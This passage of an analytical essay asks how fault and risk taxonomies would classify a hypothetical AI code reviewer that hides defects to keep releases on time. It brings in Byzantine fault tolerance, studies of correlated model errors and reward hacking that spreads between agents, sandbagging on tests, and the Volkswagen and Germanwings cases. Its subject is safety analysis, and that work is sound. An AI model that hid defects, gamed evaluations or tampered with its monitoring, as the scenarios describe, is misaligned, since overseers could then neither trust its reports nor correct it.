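| System boundary | Internal | Internal |
| Cause | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious | Nonmalicious |
| Intent | Not applicable | Nondeliberate |
| Capability | Not applicable | Accident or incompetence |
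| Persistence | Permanent | Permanent |

The first model contains malicious logic. The second belongs in the same class as a program that doesn't check whether its input fits into memory, which Avižienis and colleagues use as an example of an ordinary software flaw. But the two models have the same weights, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

The difference is sensible because faults are classified partly to prevent more of them, and the two companies have different things to prevent. The first needs to find out what else the employee touched and restrict access to its training data, while the second needs somebody to read the archives. If the second company's managers had knowingly rewarded reviewers for fast approvals, the fault would have been a bad decision instead of a mistake, and the remedy would lie with the managers.

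But the labels are less helpful for dealing with each company's model. Avižienis and colleagues recommend verifying that a system cannot do more than its specification allows, for example by hiring people to attack it. An engineer who expects malicious logic has an obvious reason to do this, but one who expects only mistakes may be content with ordinary tests. They also want a specification to list the classes of fault that its writers expect, and they warn that the writers may leave some out. If the second company trusts its staff, it may well leave out malicious logic. Its engineers would then have no particular reason to look for concealment, even though their model conceals things just as well as the first company's.

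The taxonomy defines failure better than the standards do. Under its definition, a system fails when it doesn't perform its function, and the written specification is a description of that function that may itself be faulty. A false report of "no defects" is therefore a failure even if the waterworks specified only a verdict on every file, because the company wanted to know about the defects.

### Whose objective it is

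The taxonomy separates malicious from nonmalicious faults by "the objective of the developer or of the humans interacting with the system". At the first company, the employee's objective was to earn the bribe by weakening the reviews. At the second, nobody wanted the model to withhold anything. In both cases, the model's own processing favours an on-time release over an accurate review, but none of the eight viewpoints has a category for this.

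A goal that a model acquired in training arguably needs a place in the taxonomy because it affects the choice of protection. One could object that the viewpoints mostly record where a fault came from, whereas the goal is part of what the fault is, like a programmer's missing check, which has no viewpoint of its own. But a missing check has no effect on how engineers search for it, while a model that conceals defects to get a release out may also conceal that it does so.

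Alternatively, the AI reviewer could be an *intruder* under a more generous reading of the existing text. Avižienis and colleagues list intruders among the things that can harm a system in use, and define them as malicious entities, "humans and other systems", that try to exceed their authority and, for instance, alter a service. A system in their sense can be a component of a larger one, and engineers choose where to draw the boundary. The waterworks could therefore treat its whole release process as the system and the AI reviewer as another system that supplies it with verdicts.

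The reading fits a model that used a stolen password to edit the release log, because that model would be exceeding its authority. It fits the code reviewer less well. The reviewer has authority to read programs and return verdicts, so a false verdict abuses that authority but is not obviously an attempt to exceed it. The examples of intruders also count against the reading. Apart from malicious software, they are all people or those who act for them, such as hackers and corrupt insiders, and malicious software normally has an author who wanted the harm. The classification of intrusion attempts still refers to human objectives, so even if a model counted as an intruder, the analyst would end up looking for a person.

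Redrawing the boundary is still useful in practice. Once the model is outside the system, engineers can design the release process as they would for any supplier they don't trust, by limiting the model's access and checking its verdicts. But this only assesses the process around the model, so it doesn't help a developer who has to say whether the model itself is safe.

Avižienis and colleagues came close to covering the missing case. Among future challenges that might arrive unexpectedly, they mention "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew. They attribute this possibility to systems becoming too complex for people to understand. In the same passage, they list new forms of maliciousness as a separate, more predictable challenge, which they attribute to "the dark side of human nature".

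### Dormant faults and what activates them

A fault that is not causing an error is *dormant*. It becomes active when the system receives a suitable input, called the *activation pattern*. The missing check is dormant while the cable stays in its socket.

Saboteurs also use dormancy. A logic bomb does nothing until its trigger occurs, and TechTarget's *logic bomb* entry explains that this delay lets the person who planted it time the attack and cover their tracks. The trigger might be a date or the disappearance of a certain name from the payroll. The trigger can be hard to find, but it is written in the code, so an engineer who finds it can say exactly which inputs will set off the bomb.

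The activation pattern is vaguer for Dubiński and colleagues' model. Mentioning fish or the sea makes a misaligned answer more likely, but not certain. An engineer could still describe the pattern by its subject matter and test for it by asking the model about boats.

The code reviewers, by contrast, withhold a defect if they conclude that reporting it would delay a release. They could reach that conclusion from a calendar, a comment in the program, an impatient remark by the user or an email about a deadline. The same email might have no effect if the model also learned that the release had already gone out. The inputs that activate the fault have only the model's inference in common. A model that is better at drawing inferences would react to fainter clues, so more inputs could activate the fault even if the goal stayed the same.

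Strictly speaking, the definition of activation still holds, because the model's judgement is a result of its input, but the definition is less useful to the engineer here. Normally, an engineer who knows the activation pattern can avoid it, filter it out or reproduce it in a test. Here the pattern is any situation in which the model judges that withholding is advantageous.

The taxonomy also distinguishes *solid* faults, which engineers can reliably activate, from *elusive* ones, which they cannot. Most faults that remain in large programs are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Running the program again often avoids such a fault, since the combination is unlikely to recur. The code reviewer's fault has the disadvantages of both kinds. It is solid in the office, where rerunning the review does not change the release date, but elusive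 in a laboratory, where no release is at stake and testers may never see it.

### Failures without motives

The motive is so hard to classify that one might prefer to leave it out. Computer scientists have a well-developed way to do this, which is to assume that some parts of a system may behave in any way at all and design the whole to work regardless.

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure inconsistent, or *Byzantine*, when a component gives different information to different parts of a system. This can happen without malice, as when a faulty sensor puts a marginal voltage on a wire and one controller reads it as a 1 while another reads it as a 0. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, by Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, illustrates the problem with failures observed in real systems.

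The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals surround a city and have to agree on a plan by messenger, but some may be traitors who send conflicting messages. A loyal general represents a working component of a computer, and a traitor represents a faulty one, whatever the reason for the fault.

Suppose that the waterworks has one level sensor and several controllers. Lamport and colleagues' two conditions then come to this:

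1. All working controllers use the same reading.
2. If the sensor works, they use the reading it sent.

The components exchange what the paper calls *oral messages*. The sender has complete control over the contents, so a faulty controller can misreport what it received from the sensor. But every message sent arrives, and the recipient knows who sent it and can detect when a message is missing.

### Why f faulty participants require 3f + 1

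With a sensor and two controllers, A and B, a single faulty component can defeat any procedure. In the first case, the sensor works and sends "full" to both controllers, but B is faulty and tells A it received "not full". The second condition then requires A to use "full".

A faulty sensor could send "full" to A and "not full" to B. If B correctly relays its reading to A, A has the same messages as before, "full" from the sensor and "not full" from B, so it must again use "full". By the same argument, B must use "not full", the value the sensor sent it. The two working controllers then disagree, which violates the first condition.

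A third controller, C, solves the problem. Each controller passes the sensor's reading on to the other two and then takes the majority of the three readings it has. If the sensor works and C is faulty, A gets "full" from the sensor, "full" from B and perhaps "not full" from C, so it chooses "full". B does the same. If the sensor is faulty and sends "full" to A and B but "not full" to C, the three working controllers relay what they received. Each then has two "full" readings and one "not full", and chooses "full".

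Tolerating f faulty participants takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total, so four for one fault and seven for two. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the case of three. If a procedure allowed six participants to tolerate two faulty ones, three computers could run it by each simulating two participants. One faulty computer would then make only two simulated participants faulty, which the procedure can tolerate. But three computers cannot tolerate a faulty one, so no such procedure exists. For larger f, a procedure needs further rounds in which participants also relay the reports they received from others.

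Lamport and colleagues note that if the sensor is faulty, the procedure ensures only that the controllers use the same reading, so all three may register a full tank as not full.

Motive matters again in their paper when they consider *signed messages*, which nobody can forge or alter unnoticed. Signatures make the problem much easier, since two conflicting readings signed by the same sensor show that it is faulty. With them, even a sensor and two controllers can cope with one faulty component. But the kind of signature needed depends on the kind of fault. Simple arithmetic is enough to guard against a random malfunction, because a broken processor is very unlikely to produce the right number by chance, but designing a signature to withstand what the paper calls a "malicious intelligence" is a problem in cryptography.

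### Byzantine language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to groups of AI models. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) defines a Byzantine agent to include both a model that makes mistakes through limited ability and one that acts adversarially, and assumes that the other agents cannot tell the two apart. This is an advantage for the waterworks, because a reviewer that cannot spot the flaw and one that hides it both count as faulty, and nobody has to establish which kind of reviewer gave the false report.

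*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes the opposite course. It assumes that models' errors are "incorrect but not adversarial" and concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faults, so tolerating two faults takes five agents instead of seven. In a simple vote, five are enough even without that assumption. If a reliable program collects a verdict from each of five reviewers and three give the right one, they outvote the other two, even if those two are lying. The extra participants in Lamport and colleagues' rule protect against components that send different things to different recipients, and a reviewer that reports only to the vote counter can't do that.

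The waterworks could therefore manage with a majority of good reviewers. But it needs to know how many bad ones to expect, and motive affects that number.

### How many can fail together

The 3f + 1 rule's guarantee holds only if at most f participants are faulty, and the rule does not establish that so few will be. Engineers usually justify that assumption by having participants that fail independently. Copies lack this independence, as did the two controllers that ran the same software. If four reviewers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of giving a false report, the chance that two or more do so is about 6 in 10,000. If the four are copies that always act alike, the chance is 1 in 100, and adding more copies does not reduce it.

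In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) present one of the methods that made the theory usable. To keep failures independent when someone may attack the system, they say each computer should run a different version of the program on a different operating system, with its own administrator and password. These precautions are meant to prevent one weakness from giving the adversary access to every machine. The method allows for an adversary who coordinates all the faulty computers, but it fails if the adversary gains control of too many.

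Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share almost everything that could make them fail. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) calls the independence assumption unsafe for models that check a decision together, because models from the same family may have the same biases and fail identically. If the copies have also learned the same goal, each can conclude separately that this release should not be delayed, and they will act together without communicating. Randomness in their output means the copies will not always behave alike, but this is much weaker than the independence Castro and Liskov had in mind.

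Using different models seems the natural remedy, and engineers have long tried the same with people. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs by 27 programmers failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million test cases and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

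Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell below 30 per cent.

The same pattern appears outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies, so better reviewers may be less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15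 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

These results all concern mistakes, so they do not show how often models from different developers would deliberately fail to report the same defect. Separate training might well give the models different goals, which would make this less likely. But every reviewer would see the same release date, and a shared incentive can lead even very different models to fail in the same way.

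The number of faulty participants may also change while the system is running. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the standard theory assumes a fixed, known number of them, whereas one compromised agent can infect others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that cheating could spread between AI agents without any attacker. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

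So an engineer who tested those agents one at a time would have badly underestimated f. The result doesn't apply to every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, letting reviewers read each other's verdicts before giving their own creates a risk that keeping the verdicts separate avoids.

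In experiments with school-level mathematics problems, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of AI agents often kept their consensus with far more malicious members than the theory permits, in some cases six out of seven. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst case and assumes that participants have only each other's messages to go on, whereas an agent solving a mathematics problem can check an answer by redoing the calculation.

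The waterworks could take advantage of the same thing. An engineer can easily check a report that the pump program ignores a loose cable by pulling out the cable on a test rig and watching what happens. The company can therefore investigate any defect that a single reviewer reports, without needing a majority, and one honest reviewer among seven would be enough to prevent the flood. But if all seven are copies of the model that withholds defects before a deadline, there may be no honest reviewer among them.

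## Where classifications of AI risk put the AI's own intent

The 2004 dependability taxonomy separates malicious from nonmalicious faults by what people intended, so it has no category for a goal that a system acquired in training. Researchers have since produced dozens of classifications specifically for AI. One has a category for harm that an AI system causes intentionally, while others put the same behaviour under malfunctions, tendencies or unintended harm.

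### Harm that an AI causes intentionally

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The database classifies the cause of each risk by *entity* (human or AI system), *intent* (intentional or unintentional) and *timing* (before or after deployment), with an "other" option in each category for mixed or unclear cases. A risk counts as intentional if it occurs because of "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal".

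The scheme grew out of a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI system could become dangerous "independently" or through outside causes, which were "on purpose", "by mistake" or environmental. The taxonomy applied "on purpose" only to outside causes. Slattery and colleagues classified entity and intent separately, so the scheme can include an AI that does harm on purpose.

In the 2026 paper, AI systems cause 42 per cent of the classified risks, and 35 per cent of the risks are intentional. The overlap cannot be calculated from these two figures, but an earlier version of the paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; updated 2025), gives it for a slightly smaller database. There the shares were 41 and 34 per cent, so about 14 per cent of risks (0.41 × 0.34) would be both caused by AI and intentional if the two were unrelated. The actual share was only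 8 to 10 per cent: 5 per cent after deployment, 3 per cent at mixed or unclear times, and less than 2 per cent before deployment. It was lower because the frameworks tend to present harm by people as intentional and harm by AI as accidental or ambiguous. If the share has stayed the same, about 120 to 150 of the 1,480 risks that the team has now classified by cause are intentional acts by AI.

These numbers measure how often frameworks list a risk, not how often it occurs. They also depend heavily on wording. The database also classifies risks by type of harm, and one category is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". In the earlier version, only 49 per cent of the risks in this category were classified as intentional acts by AI. For many of the rest, the original framework did not make the intent clear.

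### Whose goal counts

The definition of "intentional" does not specify whose goal the outcome must serve. When the entity is an AI, the goal would naturally be read as the AI's own, but the earlier paper's example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", where the goal is the programmer's. The category can therefore include both a model that learned to deceive in pursuit of its own goal and one that a person built to deceive.

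This matters for the two identical code reviewers, one of which was corrupted by a bribed employee. Someone classifying them could put both models under "AI, intentional", or put the corrupted one under "human, intentional" because of the bribe. The choice would depend on whether the description they read began with the employee or with the model.

A single coder classified each risk from its description, following the original authors' presentation and trying not to infer any intent they had not stated. This is a sensible rule for a catalogue, but it relies on someone else having already decided whether the failure was intentional. If a framework warns that AI systems may deceive their overseers to avoid being shut down, the coder can tell that the deception is intentional. The waterworks has only a report that reads "no defects". If the model missed the flaw, the case belongs under "AI,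 unintentional" and a lack of capability. If the model withheld it, the case belongs under "AI, intentional" and the pursuit of its own goals. The repository separates these two cases, unlike the functional safety standards, but an engineer has to know which one occurred before using the repository to classify the failure.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outside users can classify new risks reliably. Such a test would be especially useful for intent, and more informative if the users saw records of a model's behaviour instead of a framework's description of it.

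### Malfunctions and propensities

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to "reliability challenges". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the malfunctions as failures such as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. It describes loss of control as one or more AI systems operating beyond anyone's control.

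The *International AI Safety Report* reasonably classifies a model's working against its developers as a malfunction. The report's malicious uses are things people do with AI, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and its systemic risks concern matters such as employment, so such a model fits neither category. From the developers' point of view, it has malfunctioned, just as a model that invents a medical fact has.

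But the two malfunctions call for different evidence, because test results are less reliable for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They present this as a general difficulty with testing before release, not just with malfunctions.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its list of "model propensities" includes misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, discriminatory bias, and hallucination. "Propensity" describes a scheming model better than "malfunction" does, because a model that works properly can still have a propensity. But the list groups resistance to goal changes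 with hallucination, although of the two, only resistance gives a model a reason to interfere with the test for it.

### Safety, security and the dishonest sender

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want AI researchers to distinguish safety from security. They define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They put misaligned objectives under safety, along with software bugs, specification errors and the long-term risk of AI that seeks power. The adversaries they list under security are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders.

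Their main argument is that the two kinds of threat require different tools, which they illustrate with a message from Alice to Bob. If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Suppose she sends the digits 4, 7 and 2 with the last digit of their sum, which is 3. If noise changes the 7 to a 1, the digits add up to 7 instead of a number ending in 3, so Bob knows something is wrong. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could change the 7 to a 1 and the checksum to 7, and Bob would notice nothing. To prevent this, Alice needs a code that Eve can't calculate without a secret key.

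A scheming model fits neither half of the example because, like Alice, it is the sender. When the code reviewer falsely reports "no defects", the waterworks receives the message exactly as the model sent it, with a correct checksum and a valid authentication code. Both tools protect messages in transit from an honest sender, and neither can detect that the sender has lied.

Lin and colleagues could reply that they list other tools for misaligned objectives under the heading of safety, namely training methods that align a model with human values, ways to interpret its internal workings, and emergency shutdown. These are relevant to the code reviewer, but so are some of the tools they list under security, such as access control and red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. They also note that shutdown mechanisms need protection against tampering. They have human attackers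 in mind, but a model with the goal of continuing to run could have the same reason to tamper.

A scheming model is a safety problem under these definitions because its developers do not intend the harm, but defending against it also means treating it as an opponent. Lin and colleagues recommend that safety and security specialists work together on the same system. This would help if the security specialists knew that the opponent might be the model itself.

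### Particular risks and common causes

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy translate the categories AI companies use into the language of safety engineering, rather than proposing new ones. They call the traditional approach, which assesses a system where people will use it, "downstream" safety. For instance, a humanoid robot in a care home must not press too hard on frail residents, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. "Upstream" safety assesses what a general-purpose model can do, largely independently of any particular use.

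They consider four capabilities for which Google DeepMind has set warning thresholds: acquiring resources to run more copies of the model, helping to develop biological threats, automating cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They conclude that, in engineering terms, these are neither hazards nor failure modes. The ability to acquire computing power is not a failure, and whether it is dangerous depends on how it is used. The model might use the extra computers to make pictures of cats or to look for signs of cancer.

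They suggest that such capabilities most resemble *particular risks*, an existing term for failures with potentially far-reaching consequences. The standard example is an aircraft engine that bursts, which reduces thrust and throws out fragments that can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Some capabilities could also act as a *common cause*, a single problem that leads to several failures at about the same time, such as a flood or a loss of cooling. For example, an ability to speed up AI research could increase the other three capabilities.

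McDermid and colleagues do not classify scheming. They come closest when they discuss safety arguments that rely on one AI system's assessment of another. They think the two systems are prone to failing in the same way, particularly if a model has learned to "game" its evaluation.

The idea of a common cause also helps with the code reviewer. Suppose the waterworks also uses the model to write tests for the pump program and to summarise the alarms each morning. The company may think it has three protections against an overflow: the review, the tests and the summaries. But a model that favours an on-time release could approve the program, write tests that avoid the loose cable, and leave an awkward alarm out of the summary. An engineer looking for common causes would notice that all three protections depend on the same model, and could give one of them to a person. This would help whether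 the model was incompetent or deceptive.

A flood affects every pump that stands low enough, so an engineer can work out from the building plans which pumps will fail together. A scheming model, however, might undermine only the protections that stood in the way of its goal, and only when a release was at stake. Testing the three protections separately might then reveal no faults. The engineer can still find their shared dependence from a list of who does what, because that doesn't require the model to misbehave during a test.

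### One scheming model under each classification

The model classified here is the code reviewer that learned from an unread archive to withhold any defect that would delay a release.

| Classification | Where the model belongs | What else belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, by cause | AI, intentional, post-deployment | An AI that somebody programmed to deceive |
| MIT repository, by harm | AI pursuing its own goals, under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" | In the wider group, lack of capability or robustness |
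| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunction | Fabricated information and flawed code |
| EU Code of Practice | Propensity: misalignment with human intent | Discriminatory bias and hallucination |
| Lin and colleagues | Safety: misaligned objectives | Software bugs and specification errors |
| McDermid and colleagues | No class of its own; by analogy, a common cause | Flood and loss of cooling |

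A model that gives one false review might fall under reliability challenges in the *International AI Safety Report*, since one false review is hardly a loss of control. If the model went on to disable its monitoring, it would move to loss of control, though the goal behind both acts could be the same.

### What a named category changes

Engineers are less likely to overlook intentional harm by AI if a classification has a category for it. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the types of harm in their database as a checklist for design reviews, and suggest using their classifications to structure safety cases. A team that worked through the checklist would reach "AI pursuing its own goals" and have to write something about it. The team could then select the intentional acts by AI in the database and read more than a hundred descriptions of what might go wrong. Each risk is linked to quotations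 and page numbers in the original framework, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

The category has less effect on the choice of countermeasure. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the causes to set training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI systems. This advice depends on the entity but not the intent, so regulators would apply technical standards both to an AI reviewer that misses flaws and to one that hides them. This is a minor failing in a catalogue meant to give people a common vocabulary. But a company could meet all the checklist's requirements by ticking the relevant box and reporting that its model never withheld a planted flaw.

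A model can sandbag on tests for risks outside the "AI, intentional" category, so a rule that evidence must allow for a model that recognises tests would cover too little if it applied only to that category. For example, a developer might test whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The repository would normally classify that risk as human and intentional, so the rule would not apply, even though sandbagging would make the result worthless. The EU Code avoids this problem by attaching the requirement to the evaluations themselves. It asks developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation, for example by sandbagging, whichever of the listed risks they are testing for.

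## A car that recognised its emissions test and a pilot who crashed on purpose

Car regulators have also had to deal with misleading evaluations, because Volkswagen's diesel cars used their full emission controls only during the official test. Airlines have a different problem, because the pilot responsible for keeping a flight safe can also crash it deliberately. Both industries have since changed their rules, and some researchers now want to extend the precautions against human insiders to AI.

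### How the cars recognised the test

In a US emissions test, a technician drives the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The technician follows a *drive cycle*, a fixed schedule of speeds that makes results comparable between cars but is also easy for software to recognise. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to detect the standard cycles. The signals included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice to the company. On rollers, for example, a car can reach a high speed without anyone turning the steering wheel.

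When the signals matched an emissions test, the engine ran in a mode that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides, a common group of air pollutants. Otherwise the software turned down the emission controls. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

Manufacturers and the EPA also tested cars that customers were already driving, but did not find the problem. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. But a larger sample would hardly have helped if every car went through the same cycles on rollers.

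### What the road tests found

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had seen reports that some European diesel cars passed their tests but emitted far more on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesels sold in the United States: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove them around California with portable instruments measuring the exhaust. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and two were tested in the laboratory at the California Air Resources Board. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to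 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide and the other 5 to 20 times.

According to slides by West Virginia University (2019), the study received an award of only about $69,000, roughly a third of the proposed budget, and luck played a major role in the discovery.

The road tests could not show why the cars behaved differently, since a faulty sensor or a design that coped badly with hills might also have raised emissions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for certification tests. The company later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies over a scheme to sell about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen's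 applications to the EPA had included a signed statement about the cars' emission controls, according to a Justice Department court document, but such a statement is poor evidence when the applicant has something to hide.

Some of the cars developed hardware failures around 2012. According to DieselNet's account of the criminal charges, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that driving in test mode had put extra stress on the exhaust system. A mechanic who knew nothing about the software would have seen a worn part and might well have recorded a random hardware failure.

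The cars followed a rule that people had given them, as the password-locked model Cedar did, and the goal of selling cars was Volkswagen's, so the cars did not fail on purpose in the sense used here. Under the 2004 dependability taxonomy, the software counts as malicious only if the engineers wanted to cause harm. If they merely accepted the pollution in order to sell the cars, the fault was deliberate but nonmalicious, like leaving out a safety check to save money. The road tests would have exposed the excess emissions in either case.

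A European Commission working group was already preparing road tests for car approval in October 2014, when ICCT (2014) published measurements from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a test in ordinary traffic as well as in the laboratory to be approved in Europe, although the rules at first allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

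Software could in principle recognise a road test too, because the instruments add weight and the rules restrict the route. Remote sensing, in which roadside instruments measure the exhaust of passing cars, would be harder to recognise. *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars*, from the ICCT, uses such measurements alongside government and independent tests.

The waterworks could check its AI code reviewer in a similar way. After the model has reviewed a set of real programs, an engineer would pick some at random and search them for defects it had not reported. Real releases depend on these reviews, so a model that withholds defects before a deadline would have the same reason to do so here. But this check is harder than measuring exhaust, because no instrument counts missed defects and the engineer may overlook them too. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, evidence from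 ordinary use may also come too late, after a criminal has used the model in an attack.

### Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit shortly after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. Within half a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest altitude it accepts. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit the ground in the French Alps, and everyone on board died.

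In *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, attributes the crash to a deliberate and planned action by the co-pilot. The investigators found no fault in the aircraft that could have contributed, and the autopilot had followed the co-pilot's commands.

On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. The BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude, but French air traffic controllers' screens did not yet display it.

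### Why the door stayed shut

Aviation authorities required stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the door on this aircraft was bulletproof. Its designers had allowed for a pilot who falls unconscious. A crew member outside can type an emergency code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If the pilot does nothing, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot who fears that a hijacker is using the code can move a switch to LOCK, which keeps the door shut and disables the keypad for five minutes, and can repeat this as often as necessary. The designers had also allowed for a power failure, which unlocks the door.

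The cockpit door lock is designed on the assumption that a pilot who doesn't respond needs help and that a pilot who refuses entry is keeping out a threat. The Germanwings co-pilot was conscious and kept the door locked. The cockpit recorder picked up one request for entry from the keypad, four calls on the intercom and then violent blows on the door, which held.

The people who wrote the rules had assumed that security threats came from outside the cockpit. The BEA considered several changes, including fingerprint readers and moving the toilet inside the secure area, but recommended none of them. It concluded that each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. It also considered an attack from the cabin a greater threat than another crash like this one.

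### How a deliberate act changes the arithmetic

Aviation doctors already had a numerical target for pilots who become incapacitated. Some European countries use the *1 per cent rule*, which starts from an acceptable rate of one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation has four steps:

1. At most a tenth of the risk should come from pilot failure, and at most a tenth of that from medical incapacitation. This leaves 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.
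2. Incapacitation matters mainly in the critical phases of a flight, which take up at most a tenth of it. The acceptable rate can therefore be ten times higher, 10⁻⁸.
3. The second pilot fails to take over at most once in a hundred times, so the rate can be a hundred times higher still, 10⁻⁶.
4. A year has roughly 10⁴ hours. A pilot may therefore have a 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 1 per cent chance of becoming incapacitated in a year.

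The third step fails if the second pilot is locked out or has to fight a colleague for the controls. Without that step, the acceptable risk falls to 0.01 per cent a year, the target the BEA suggests for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash.

The BEA says the target should be "at least" a hundred times lower, and the second step is a reason to lower it further. A heart attack is no more likely during a landing than at any other time, but the co-pilot chose to act during the cruise, which the calculation treats as the safe part of the flight. Dropping the second step as well would give a target of 0.001 per cent.

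Probably no one could show that a pilot meets either target. Serious disorders with sudden psychosis are rare and hard to predict, and patients can hide their symptoms. The BEA thinks closer psychiatric follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness might keep the risk within 1 per cent, but finds no proof that it would keep it within 0.01 per cent.

### Screening pilots and adding a second person

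The co-pilot had a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009. The aviation doctors who later examined him knew this and found him fit to fly. From December 2014 he consulted several private doctors, one of whom diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash. Neither he nor the private doctors informed the authorities. The system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses, and he stood to lose his income and career if he did.

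The BEA therefore recommends giving pilots less reason to hide an illness. It wants airlines to reduce the financial consequences of losing a licence and to offer confidential support from other pilots. It also asks for specific follow-up of pilots with a psychiatric history, conditions under which pilots may fly while taking antidepressants, and clear rules on when doctors must report a dangerous patient.

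Three days after the crash, the European regulator, EASA (2015), advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant can come in and, in an emergency, open the door. The BEA expected this to make a deliberate crash harder but not impossible. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain flew an aircraft into the ground with the co-pilot in the cockpit, killing 44 people. The BEA also warned that letting another person into the cockpit could create a new security risk.

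EASA (2016) published a summary in May of a survey on how well the advice was working. That July, the regulator loosened the advice and left the decision to each airline. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times, although airlines may use other measures if they demonstrate equivalent safety. The advice is still not mandatory.

The new bulletin lists the Germanwings crash among its reasons, but its stated aim is to protect against a pilot becoming incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. Experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, also reassured the regulator. A precaution that works against both illness and deliberate crashes is easier to justify, because nobody has to estimate how often deliberate crashes will happen.

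### Precautions at nuclear sites

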